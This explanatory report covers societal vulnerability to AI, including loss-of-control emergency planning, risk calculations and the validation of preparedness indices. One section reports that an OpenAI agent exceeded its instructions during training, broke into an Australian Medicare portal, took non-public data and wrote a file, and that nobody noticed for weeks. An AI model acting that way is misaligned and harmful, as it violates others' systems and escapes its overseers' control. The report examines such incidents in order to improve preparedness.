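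| What can each agent reach? | Its accounts and connections, compared with what its task requires | The scheduling agent can also log in to the pump controls, because both agents use the same account |
| What may it do without approval? | Actions that are hard to reverse or affect the public | The pump agent may change the pressure by up to 10%; an engineer must approve anything larger |
| How fast can staff stop it? | A timed drill, by day and at night | Six minutes by day and 50 at night |
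| Can the service continue without it? | A day of running the service by hand | Only two employees still know how |
| Who would hear about an incident, and when? | A test message to each outside contact | The regulator's address is a shared inbox that staff read once a day |

The shared account is an example of the first route to a state of vulnerability. Nobody decided that the scheduling agent should control the pumps, but it can. Creating separate accounts would fix the problem in an afternoon. The lack of trained staff will take longer to fix, and it makes the shutdown times less reassuring. A manager who knows that stopping the agent could cut off the water will hesitate, and the drill did not measure that delay. The drill also started when someone raised the alarm, so it did not measure how long a fault might go unnoticed.

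The answers apply only to the agents the company uses now. Staff who stopped today's pump agent in six minutes might not be able to stop a much more capable one. An outsider would also struggle to get most of these answers, since even the indicators of agent autonomy in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* rely on what a company publishes.

### Who would respond

For governments, the closest equivalent to the water company's drill is emergency planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found gaps at every stage. Governments and developers had no shared way to recognise an incident. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and people could modify openly available models unmonitored. There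 were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls were essential but might not be enough to contain an advanced system.

Somani and colleagues recommend a common definition of loss of control, agreed procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises, and protection for employees who report problems. They also recommend that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. Most of these measures cost little compared with building an advanced model, and an assessor can easily check whether they exist.

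The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran two such exercises in April and June 2025 around an urgent loss-of-control scenario at a leading AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, they showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed warning levels, which partly supply the missing thresholds. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. A government would still have to decide what to do at each level.

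Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already urged the US government to prepare for such emergencies, including loss of control as one of three scenarios. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This shows that the authorities take the danger seriously, but not that anyone could respond in time.

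### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened during internal training and evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

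Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| What happened | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
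| The agency's security staff saw the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirmed the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator had heard | 19 September | 92 |

By Stix and colleagues' standard, this was a deviation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. There is also no sign that OpenAI tried to stop the agent and failed. More worryingly, nobody seems to have known there was anything to stop. OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

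The incident also shows a gap in IST's levels, which classify incidents largely by whether they occur in real use. The agent broke into a real server while it was still in OpenAI's training and evaluation process.

### What the breach says about the Australian index

In their 2025 trial of SCAF, Gandhi and colleagues reported that 15% of government bodies met the required cyber practices. They also found no documented government use of AI incident databases, which they thought could mean that the government lacked a systematic view of AI failures. As a strength, they listed a national cyber centre that responds to incidents around the clock.

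The breach does not prove that the low figures were right, though both it and the government's own review seem to support them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that incident procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

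But the trial assessed Australia's vulnerability to people who misuse AI, not to an agent that exceeds its instructions. Its figures also would not have predicted most of the delay, because OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days and measures of Australian cyber practice don't cover how quickly an American company examines its own records. A government database of AI incidents would not have helped either, since nobody in the government knew the incident had happened.

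A national score also could not explain why the agent succeeded against one agency and not another. Before it turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which has the same national score. Evidence about the agency itself was more informative. *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTechReview, 2024) reports that in 2024 the national audit office called Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". But that audit mainly assessed whether the agency could keep running and recover after a major attack, which this breach did not test.

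Even if an index covered the right risk, one event would be weak evidence about its accuracy, because an index describes how likely or how severe harm is, and a well-prepared country can be unlucky. Suppose that 50% of poorly prepared countries and 30% of well-prepared ones suffer a breach like this in a given year. An assessor who thought Australia equally likely to be in either group should, after one breach, put the chance that it is poorly prepared at about 63% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3)). To test the index properly, researchers would need data on many attempts by similar agents, including failed ones, in countries with different scores.

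The government's reaction is evidence about adaptive capacity. By November it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. If parliament passes the laws, the 83-day delay should shrink. But a reporting deadline cannot shorten the first 54 days unless it also leads companies to look for such incidents sooner.

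### Whether preparation is worth the effort

The argument for preparing society is that it gives people more time to respond. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so society would routinely need to recover from them. People can also eventually contain most of the concrete scenarios in the *Playbook*. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports operate very slowly until people take the systems offline. If hospitals could work from paper records, fewer patients would die during the days of disruption, and the authorities could disconnect the system sooner because doing so would cause less harm.

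Opponents argue that no preparation would help against a sufficiently capable system, so effort should go into making sure that the model does not act against people's wishes in the first place. Supporters of preparation concede part of this. Somani and colleagues say that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND survey of 24 American experts, found limited optimism about such measures. However, the experts answered in early 2025, before incidents like the Medicare breach.

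In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible", and criticizes researchers for concentrating almost exclusively on alignment and prevention. An emergency response comes too late in the impossible cases, but Gruetzemacher still thinks earlier investment in resilience could help by reducing what an AI system can attack.

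Both views can be right about different systems. The important disagreement is about how long the world will have systems that can do great damage but cannot defeat a prepared response. Drills and paper records could save many lives if that period lasts ten years, but if it lasts six months, they will hardly have time to help, and the outcome will depend almost entirely on the safety of the model.

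The two kinds of work compete less for money and staff than the argument suggests. A water company cannot align a model, and few alignment researchers would otherwise train water company staff to run pumps by hand. Competition is more likely inside governments and AI companies, where the same few experts may have to choose between studying a model and planning for its failure. Preparation could also do harm if it made people overconfident. A government that had passed every drill might allow AI agents into power stations when it would otherwise have kept them out, and so increase the vulnerability that the drills were meant to reduce.

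## From vulnerability to risk estimates and decisions

A government that has to choose between emergency drills, faster patching and better backups needs to estimate how much harm each would prevent. A vulnerability assessment can supply part of that estimate. The rest depends on how often attackers try and how much harm each successful attack causes.

### The expected-loss calculation

In the hospital example, a new AI model made attackers more skilled. The chance that an attack on a randomly chosen hospital succeeds rose from 10% to 35% in country A and from 2% to 8% in country B. Earlier, a successful attack cost more in B because hospitals there recovered slowly. Suppose now that hospitals in both countries recover equally fast, that attackers make 200 serious attempts a year in each country, and that a successful attack costs £1 million on average. With N for the number of attempts,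 V for the success probability and D for the mean loss, the expected loss per year is

L = N × V × D

| | Attempts (N) | Success probability (V) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, before the model | 200 | 10% | £20 million |
| Country A, after the model | 200 | 35% | £70 million |
| Country A, after the model and a repair programme | 200 | 15% | £30 million |
| Country B, before the model | 200 | 2% | £4 million |
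| Country B, after the model | 200 | 8% | £16 million |

The model adds £50 million a year to losses in A and £12 million a year to losses in B. A's repair programme saves £40 million a year, so it is worth funding if it costs less than that each year. A would still lose £10 million a year more than it did before the model.

Vulnerability, as disaster researchers use the term, affects the cost of a successful attack as well as V. If A's hospitals bought offline backups that halved this cost, the expected loss would fall from £70 million to £35 million without preventing any attacks. With both the repairs and the backups, it would be £15 million. The backups save £35 million on their own but only £15 million once the repairs are in place, so a ministry that added up the separate savings would overestimate the total.

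Because the three quantities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by 10% saves A the same £7 million. The ministry can therefore ask whether it is cheapest to get a 10% cut by deterring attackers, securing hospitals or speeding up recovery.

An average also doesn't show how losses are spread. Twenty attacks a year at £1 million each and a 2% yearly chance of a £1 billion disaster both have an expected annual loss of £20 million. A health ministry can budget for the attacks, but the disaster could overwhelm it. For rare, severe harms, the probability that losses will exceed some amount is more useful than the average.

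### When the number of attempts changes

So far the number of attempts has stayed at 200. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits this number into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, since AI could raise both. Suppose the 200 attempts came from 40 groups making five each. The new model brings in 20 more groups that previously lacked the skill, and automation lets every group make six attempts. A now faces 360 attempts, and its expected loss rises from £70 million to £126 million. The repair programme would now save £72 million a year instead of £40 million.

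Attackers may also respond to the repairs. Suppose once A's hospitals are harder to break into, attackers redirect 80 of the original 200 attempts to country C, where half of all attacks succeed. A's loss falls to £18 million, and C's rises by £40 million. A's ministry would record a saving of £52 million, more than it had expected, but the two countries together would save only £12 million. If more than 65% of the redirected attacks succeeded, the programme would increase the total loss.

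Some attackers might give up instead of moving, so an assessor needs evidence from outside the country that made the repairs. A rise in attacks on neighbouring countries soon after A's programme would suggest that some of the harm had moved.

### Scenario-based estimation

A real estimate has to cover many kinds of attack, each with several stages. In their paper on open problems in risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for doing this. One is the scenario-based method that Murray and colleagues developed at the research organisation SaferAI.

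The assessor first chooses scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as criminals who lock hospital records for ransom. The assessor then divides each scenario into stages and estimates the risk without AI. Next, the assessor picks measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and asks experts how a model with a given score would change each part of the scenario. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. Finally, a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times and recalculates the loss each time. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly losses will exceed £100 million".

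Assessors can use data on defences to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at each stage. Suppose an attacker in country A has a 70% chance of getting into a hospital's network, then a 62.5% chance of reaching the patient records, and then an 80% chance of locking them before anyone notices. Multiplying these gives the 35% success probability. If faster patching cuts the chance of getting in from 70% to 30%, the success probability falls to 15%. An assessor who had measured patching times in A's hospitals could use them to estimate that change.

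Treating the uncertain stages of an attack as unrelated can distort a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models do this, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has two stages, and experts think the AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each stage, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average for each stage is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance that the attack succeeds. But the same AI model carries out both stages, so the attack succeeds 81% of the time if the model is strong and 9% if it is weak, an average of 45%. If there were 200 attempts and each success caused a £1 million loss, multiplying the averages would understate the expected loss by £18 million.

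### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, make the other proposal in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each point, or node, stands for something that can be in one of several states, such as how quickly a hospital patches its software. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states.

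A small network for country A could have arrows from patching speed and attackers' skill to the success of an attack. The assessor fills in the probability of success for each combination of speed and skill.

| Hospitals in country A | Share of hospitals | Success probability before the model | Success probability after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch quickly | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| Patch slowly | 50% | 18% | 60% |
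| All | 100% | 10% | 35% |

If the repair programme raised the share that patch quickly to 90%, the success probability after the model would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that assessors change one node at a time to find which defence would reduce the risk most.

An assessor can also reason backwards from an event to its causes. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers already have the new model, and then hears that an attack on a hospital that patches quickly has succeeded. Such an attack succeeds 10% of the time with the model and 2% without it, so the ministry should raise its estimate to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%. Without data on how quickly hospitals patch, it would learn less from the same attack.

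Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up information or access. One node in the network is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which could depend on how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools and how well existing filters detect the messages. Countermeasures also belong in the network. They do not fill in a complete network or calculate the risk of phishing, so the case study shows how to set out the problem but does not test whether the method gives good answers.

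Bayesian networks quickly become hard to fill in. A node that depends on two others, each with two possible states, needs probabilities for four combinations. If it depends on ten, it needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent how attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other. An assessor could represent each month separately, but would then need many more probabilities.

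The scenario-based method has a similar weakness, because it usually assumes a fixed set of defences. It also covers only the scenarios that someone chose. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on total risk. A ministry can still use a lower bound to decide that patching deserves more money than staff training, provided the omitted scenarios would not reverse that ranking. But a developer cannot use one to show that a model's total risk is below a limit.

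Using both a scenario model and a network could help the ministry choose between measures even when the two loss estimates differ. If the model estimates A's losses at £40 million and the network estimates £90 million, but both rank patching ahead of training, the ministry can act on the ranking while the dispute about the total continues.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used probabilistic risk assessment to identify the ways a system could fail and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to general-purpose AI. Assessors start from features of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach, and trace how each could harm society. They record their assumptions and combine their estimates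 in a report card.

Murray and colleagues give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. Data on hospitals' defences are mostly relevant to the last probability.

For new or very rare events, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands to exact figures. This is more honest when nobody can say whether a probability is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 5,000, but bands can hide the effect of a defence. If one band ran from £10 million to £100 million, country A would be in it before the model, after it and after the repairs. Country B would move up a band when its losses rose from £4 million to £16 million, even though A's losses rose by four times as much. Bands are therefore more useful for finding the worst dangers than for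 deciding on a repair budget.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks and model how those risks would lead to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues' paper on open problems, the code calls for "state of the art" methods in its measure on risk modelling but does not define the term. They add that researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

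The phrase alone does not specify how much a developer should find out about the people its model could harm. Two developers with equally capable models could use the same respected method and still report different losses. One might assume that hospitals everywhere resemble those in B and report an added loss of £12 million per country, while the other might use data from A and report £50 million. A regulator who saw only the totals might conclude that the second model was more dangerous. Regulators could prevent that mistake without settling on one method by requiring developers to state which defences they assumed and where their data came from.

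### Which risks to test for

Gandhi and colleagues suggest using country assessments to decide which risks deserve most attention before a model's release. If a country is resilient to cyberattacks, a model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority there. If it is not, developers might choose more demanding tests.

Vulnerability data can also show how precise a test needs to be. Suppose testers estimate attackers' skill with the new model at 60, give or take two points. In country A, 25% of hospitals have resistance below 58 and 45% have resistance below 62, so even this small uncertainty means expected losses could be anywhere from £50 million to £90 million. If few hospitals had resistance between 58 and 62, a more precise test would hardly change the estimate, and the testers could do more good by working on another risk.

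This approach could lead a developer to stop testing for a capability because present defences against it are good. The developer would then not notice if its next model could overcome those defences. It would be safer to keep a cheap test for every serious risk and use the country data to decide where to add expensive ones.

### How strict safeguards should be

Some developers specify in their capability thresholds which defences a model would have to defeat. In their review of company policies, Jackson and colleagues quote a threshold from Meta for a model that can break into a fully patched company network with multi-factor authentication, without human help. OpenAI's equivalent refers to "reasonably hardened targets".

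Naming the defences makes a threshold easier to test, but these are high standards. A model that fails against a fully patched network could still break into many of A's slow-patching hospitals, and a developer that looked only at the threshold might release it without further safeguards. If the threshold described typical hospital defences, more models would reach it.

California's law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Whether a cyberattack on hospitals would kill that many people depends on how long they can treat patients without their computers, so a developer cannot apply this definition properly without some estimate of vulnerability.

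No calculation can determine how much harm is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society and point out that the people who bear the risk of cyberattacks mostly did not choose it and have little influence over it. A vulnerability assessor can tell them what a proposed limit would mean. For example, if attackers make 200 attempts on hospitals a year, a 10% success probability would lead to about 20 successful attacks.

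### Giving defenders access first

A developer can also give defenders a new model before releasing it more widely. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend releasing systems in stages to give society time to adapt. They argue that the most advanced models could find and fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them with the weaker models available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues add that governments could encourage developers to offer early or discounted access for this purpose. They cite a 2025 case in which Google's Big Sleep, an agent that helps researchers find unknown flaws, thwarted an attempt to exploit one.

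The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast defenders can use it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by six months to a year.

Suppose country A has 200 hospitals. Cutting the success probability from 35% to 15% means securing 40 of the 70 that are open to attack. If defenders can secure seven a month, they will need almost six months, so a six-month lead would be just long enough. With a three-month lead, they would secure only 21, leaving about a quarter of all the hospitals open to attack. Doubling the repair rate would help as much as doubling the lead. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger suggests that slow repair often limits defenders.

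The benefit of early access also depends on which defenders get it. A company whose software runs in every hospital can protect more patients with early access than any single hospital could, though only if hospitals install its patches. Hospitals with no security staff would get little from a model that finds flaws, but they might gain more from a trusted service that uses the model to test their systems and helps repair them. Wider access raises the chance that someone leaks or misuses the model, so developers have a reason to keep the group small for the most dangerous capabilities.

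Early access may not be enough to give defenders the advantage. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all, and cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers in the short term. Bengio and colleagues warn that research on defensive tools can produce better ways to attack. A vulnerability assessment can help estimate how many defenders would be ready to use such a tool, but not whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from it.

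### Where governments should spend

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain from an AI capability to its effects on society. A developer creates the capability, it becomes available, someone uses it in a dangerous way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider consequences. They call interventions that change the first two links "capability-modifying" and anything that reduces harm once a capability is available "adaptation."

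They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. Making the staff's contact details hard to find is avoidance. Training staff to recognise such messages is defence. Keeping false documents on the manufacturer's servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files is a remedy. In the hospital calculation, avoidance mainly reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the success probability, and remedies reduce the loss from each success.

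Bengio and colleagues classify measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. The table lists some of their examples and the quantity in the hospital calculation that each kind of measure would mainly change.

| Function | For cyberattacks | For biological attacks | Quantity it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Multi-factor authentication | Screening of DNA orders | Success probability |
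| Absorb | Isolating infected systems while backups keep vital services running | Contact tracing and quarantine | Loss per success |
| Recover | Rebuilding systems from offline backups without paying a ransom | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Loss per success |
| Adapt | Rewards for good security, and incident reports that others can learn from | Stronger international rules | Any of the three, in later years |

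"Adaptation" has different meanings in the two schemes. Bernardi and colleagues include multi-factor authentication, while Bengio and colleagues reserve "adapt" for changes that make society less vulnerable to future shocks. Bengio and colleagues also say one measure can serve several functions.

A government can use either scheme to look for gaps. If country A had spent its whole budget on resisting attacks, its hospitals might have no way to treat patients when one succeeded. Money spent in one place can also be wasted because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups could remain closed if the company that restores them was busy with 50 other hospitals.

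A government cannot use either scheme to determine how well a measure works. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most of these measures work against AI-related harms, and the examples they give come from hazards that did not involve AI. For a real country in country A's position, the fall in the success probability from 35% to 15% would be a guess.

The ministry could still decide by working out how effective the programme would need to be. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of £1 million from each success, each percentage-point cut in the success probability saves £2 million a year. A programme that costs £25 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the probability by at least 12.5 points. The ministry could start by repairing systems at 20 hospitals, have a security team attack those hospitals and an unrepaired comparison group before and after the repairs, and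 expand the programme if the improvement was large enough. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a similar cycle, in which governments measure the effect of each adaptation and expand, change or drop it.

### Safeguards that differ by country

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards, including when a model refuses a request, to how vulnerable and well prepared each country is. This seems fair at first. Security researchers in well-defended country B could use the model freely, while in country A it would refuse anything that might help an attack on a hospital.

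However, a developer can at best apply the rule according to the user's location, even when the vulnerable victim is elsewhere. A criminal in B, or one who makes a connection appear to come from B, could use the unrestricted model against hospitals in A. The restrictions in A would then do little to protect its hospitals, and they would prevent A's own security staff from using the model to find flaws.

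The proposal fails completely for open-weight models, because the developer cannot enforce any rule once people have downloaded the weights. If attackers can choose their targets, the least defended places will bear most of the risk. With 200 attempts in each country, A and B together lose £86 million a year. If all 400 attempts went to A, B would lose nothing, but the total loss would rise to £140 million.

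For harms that cross borders, safeguards would therefore have to suit the least defended country that the model's users can reach. Researchers in B would then lose useful help because of weaknesses in A's hospitals. This gives B and the developer a reason to help pay to fix those weaknesses, since better defences in A could justify looser safeguards everywhere.

Local rules make more sense when the user is also the person at risk. A chatbot that responds to someone in a mental-health crisis should consider which services exist where that person lives. Here a country assessment could directly improve the safeguard, and few people would have a reason to disguise their location.

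### Who bears the burden

All of this can look like a way to make the public deal with harm that AI companies cause. In the hospital example, a developer releases a model that adds £50 million to A's yearly losses, and taxpayers in A pay for the repairs. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* states the objection that talk of resilience can make technological change seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people who must adjust to it. The paper, by Simons and her colleagues, adds that technology companies have used the term "resilience" in promotional material about their opposition to regulation.

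The main reply, from Bernardi and colleagues, is that harmful capabilities will spread whatever any one developer does. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Some of those will release models without safeguards, and others will lose control of their models through leaks or theft, so hospitals cannot rely on every developer to be careful.

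This evidence supports the reply better for existing capabilities than for new ones. It shows that a given level of performance becomes cheaper after someone has reached it, but the leading developers still influence when a new level is first reached. If a developer delayed the model by six months, A would avoid £25 million in added losses and could repair many of its hospitals in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and they want companies to test their models before release and report the risks.

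The spread of capabilities also does not determine who should pay for resilience. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, which gives them little incentive to invest in it. Known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect society, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Governments could shift some of the cost through liability rules or compulsory insurance. Tax credits would also encourage companies to invest in resilience, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

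Those who run the hospitals are partly responsible. A was losing £20 million a year before the model existed, and a developer can reasonably say that it did not cause those losses. The added £50 million required both the model and the unrepaired hospitals, so the calculation cannot show how to divide the blame, though it can show how each side could reduce the loss. A ministry that repairs its hospitals before the model's release avoids £40 million of the yearly loss, and a developer that warns the ministry six months ahead may give it time to do so.

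## Why these assessments are hard to do and to trust

A ministry that plans repairs from a poor assessment can spend its whole budget and still leave the weakest hospitals as they were. No AI-assisted disaster has yet happened on a national scale, so nobody can check an assessment of a country's vulnerability to AI against one. Researchers have checked older assessments against a pandemic and a hurricane, and the results give reason to be cautious about the new ones.

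### The index that put the United States first

The Global Health Security Index, which supplied many of the health figures in the Australian trial of SCAF, gives 195 countries a score out of 100. Its first edition came out in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points, more than twice the average of 40.2.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The share of people aged 65 or over predicted deaths, and the score added nothing useful to that prediction. The score also did little to help predict how soon a country would find its first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive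 from China. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* lists other studies with similarly poor results.

Even a good index could have given higher scores to countries that later reported higher COVID-19 death rates. Countries with plenty of laboratories and reliable death registers record more of their COVID-19 deaths. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus took hold earlier in many of them. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed the pattern largely to such causes. The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates across the major EU countries and Britain was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020,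 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for under-reporting and age in 183 countries. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had at American rates:

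ratio = excess deaths / Σ_i u_i p_i

Here u_i is the US COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country. Suppose the US rate were 0.1% for people under 65 and 2% for people 65 and over, and two countries of 10 million people each had 30,000 excess deaths. A country with 500,000 people 65 and over would have had 19,500 deaths at US rates, so its ratio is 1.54. A country with 2 million would have had 48,000, so its ratio is 0.63. The second country did much better after adjusting for age, although the raw death rates are the same.

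In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) later studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. The answer depends on the measure of deaths and the countries compared.

| Study | Measure of deaths | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths to July 2020 | More deaths (correlation 0.31) |
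| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths in 2020–21, not corrected for age | No clear relation (0.11) |
| | The same, corrected for age | Fewer deaths (−0.39) |
| | Corrected for age and income, using estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist* | No relation |
| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, all 59 countries | Fewer deaths |
| | The same, with advanced and emerging economies separated | Mostly no clear relation |

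The corrected result is better evidence than the early comparisons, but it is fragile. Ledesma and colleagues took their main estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's in countries that scored below 40. Few of these countries count deaths reliably, so all the estimates come from statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, which is plausible, since a study in Zambia found ten times as many deaths as the official count. But if IHME's model infers deaths from conditions that also lower a country's score, the model itself creates part of the relation between scores and deaths. Several members of the team also work for organisations that produce the index, although they reported the contrary results openly. *Pandemic preparedness improves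 national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports a similar reversal after corrections for missing data and age.

Jang and colleagues avoided modelled death counts, but doing so excluded most poor countries. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Dividing the countries into two groups makes a weak relation harder to detect, so the index may still have some value within each group. Even so, Ledesma and colleagues' results support Jang and colleagues' conclusion. The part of the index most closely related to deaths was the "risk environment", which includes how effective a government is. It was also the only part related to deaths under all three sets of estimates. The United States ranked first overall, but among 57 high-income countries it came 30th on risk environment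 and 41st on its age-corrected death ratio.

Ledesma and colleagues tested the index's indicators one at a time, including three used in the Australian trial: risk communication, health supply chains and oversight of dual-use research. None had a clear relation with deaths once they allowed for income. The indicators may still be useful. Oversight of research can stop someone from creating a dangerous pathogen, but it doesn't protect people from a virus that is already spreading. A natural pandemic is therefore the wrong test of this indicator, and nobody has a suitable one.

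Using the index for Australia raises a further problem. According to PHCC, a New Zealand publisher of public-health briefings, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality outside island jurisdictions but had no meaningful relation to it among islands. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, as Australia did, and the index may not measure that ability well.

### Tests against a hurricane and other disasters

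Researchers have built many indices of social vulnerability to natural disasters from data such as age, income and housing, but have seldom tested them. For *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (2019), Rufat, Tate and colleagues searched a decade of research and found only 11 studies that compared such an index with what happened in a disaster.

They then tested four models on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012, and controlled for water depth. The models were best at explaining where people applied for housing assistance and poor at explaining property loss. Applications are easier to explain because poverty affects both the index and who applies. The assistance is mainly for losses that insurance does not cover and for people who cannot afford a disaster loan.

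*Validating Resilience in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2016) compares five American indices with three outcomes. Four explained damage as expected, three explained deaths, and only two explained official disaster declarations. Whether an index is valid therefore depends on which outcome it is used to explain.

Rufat and colleagues suggest that researchers choose an outcome by completing the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then …". Gandhi and colleagues do not complete it for SCAF. A health ministry could do so for one indicator: "If a hospital patches slowly, then attacks on it will succeed more often." In country A, before the new AI model, attacks succeeded against 2% of hospitals that patched quickly and 18% of those that patched slowly. With 100 attempts a year on each group, the ministry would expect about two successes against the fast patchers and 18 against the slow ones,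 so a single year of records could show that patching speed belongs in the assessment.

No one can test a whole national index so quickly. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, which gave researchers 183 results to compare, but an AI-assisted attack might hit only one country, once. The hospital test also covers only past attacks. It would not show whether fast patching helps against phone calls that use an AI imitation of a manager's voice to get passwords from staff.

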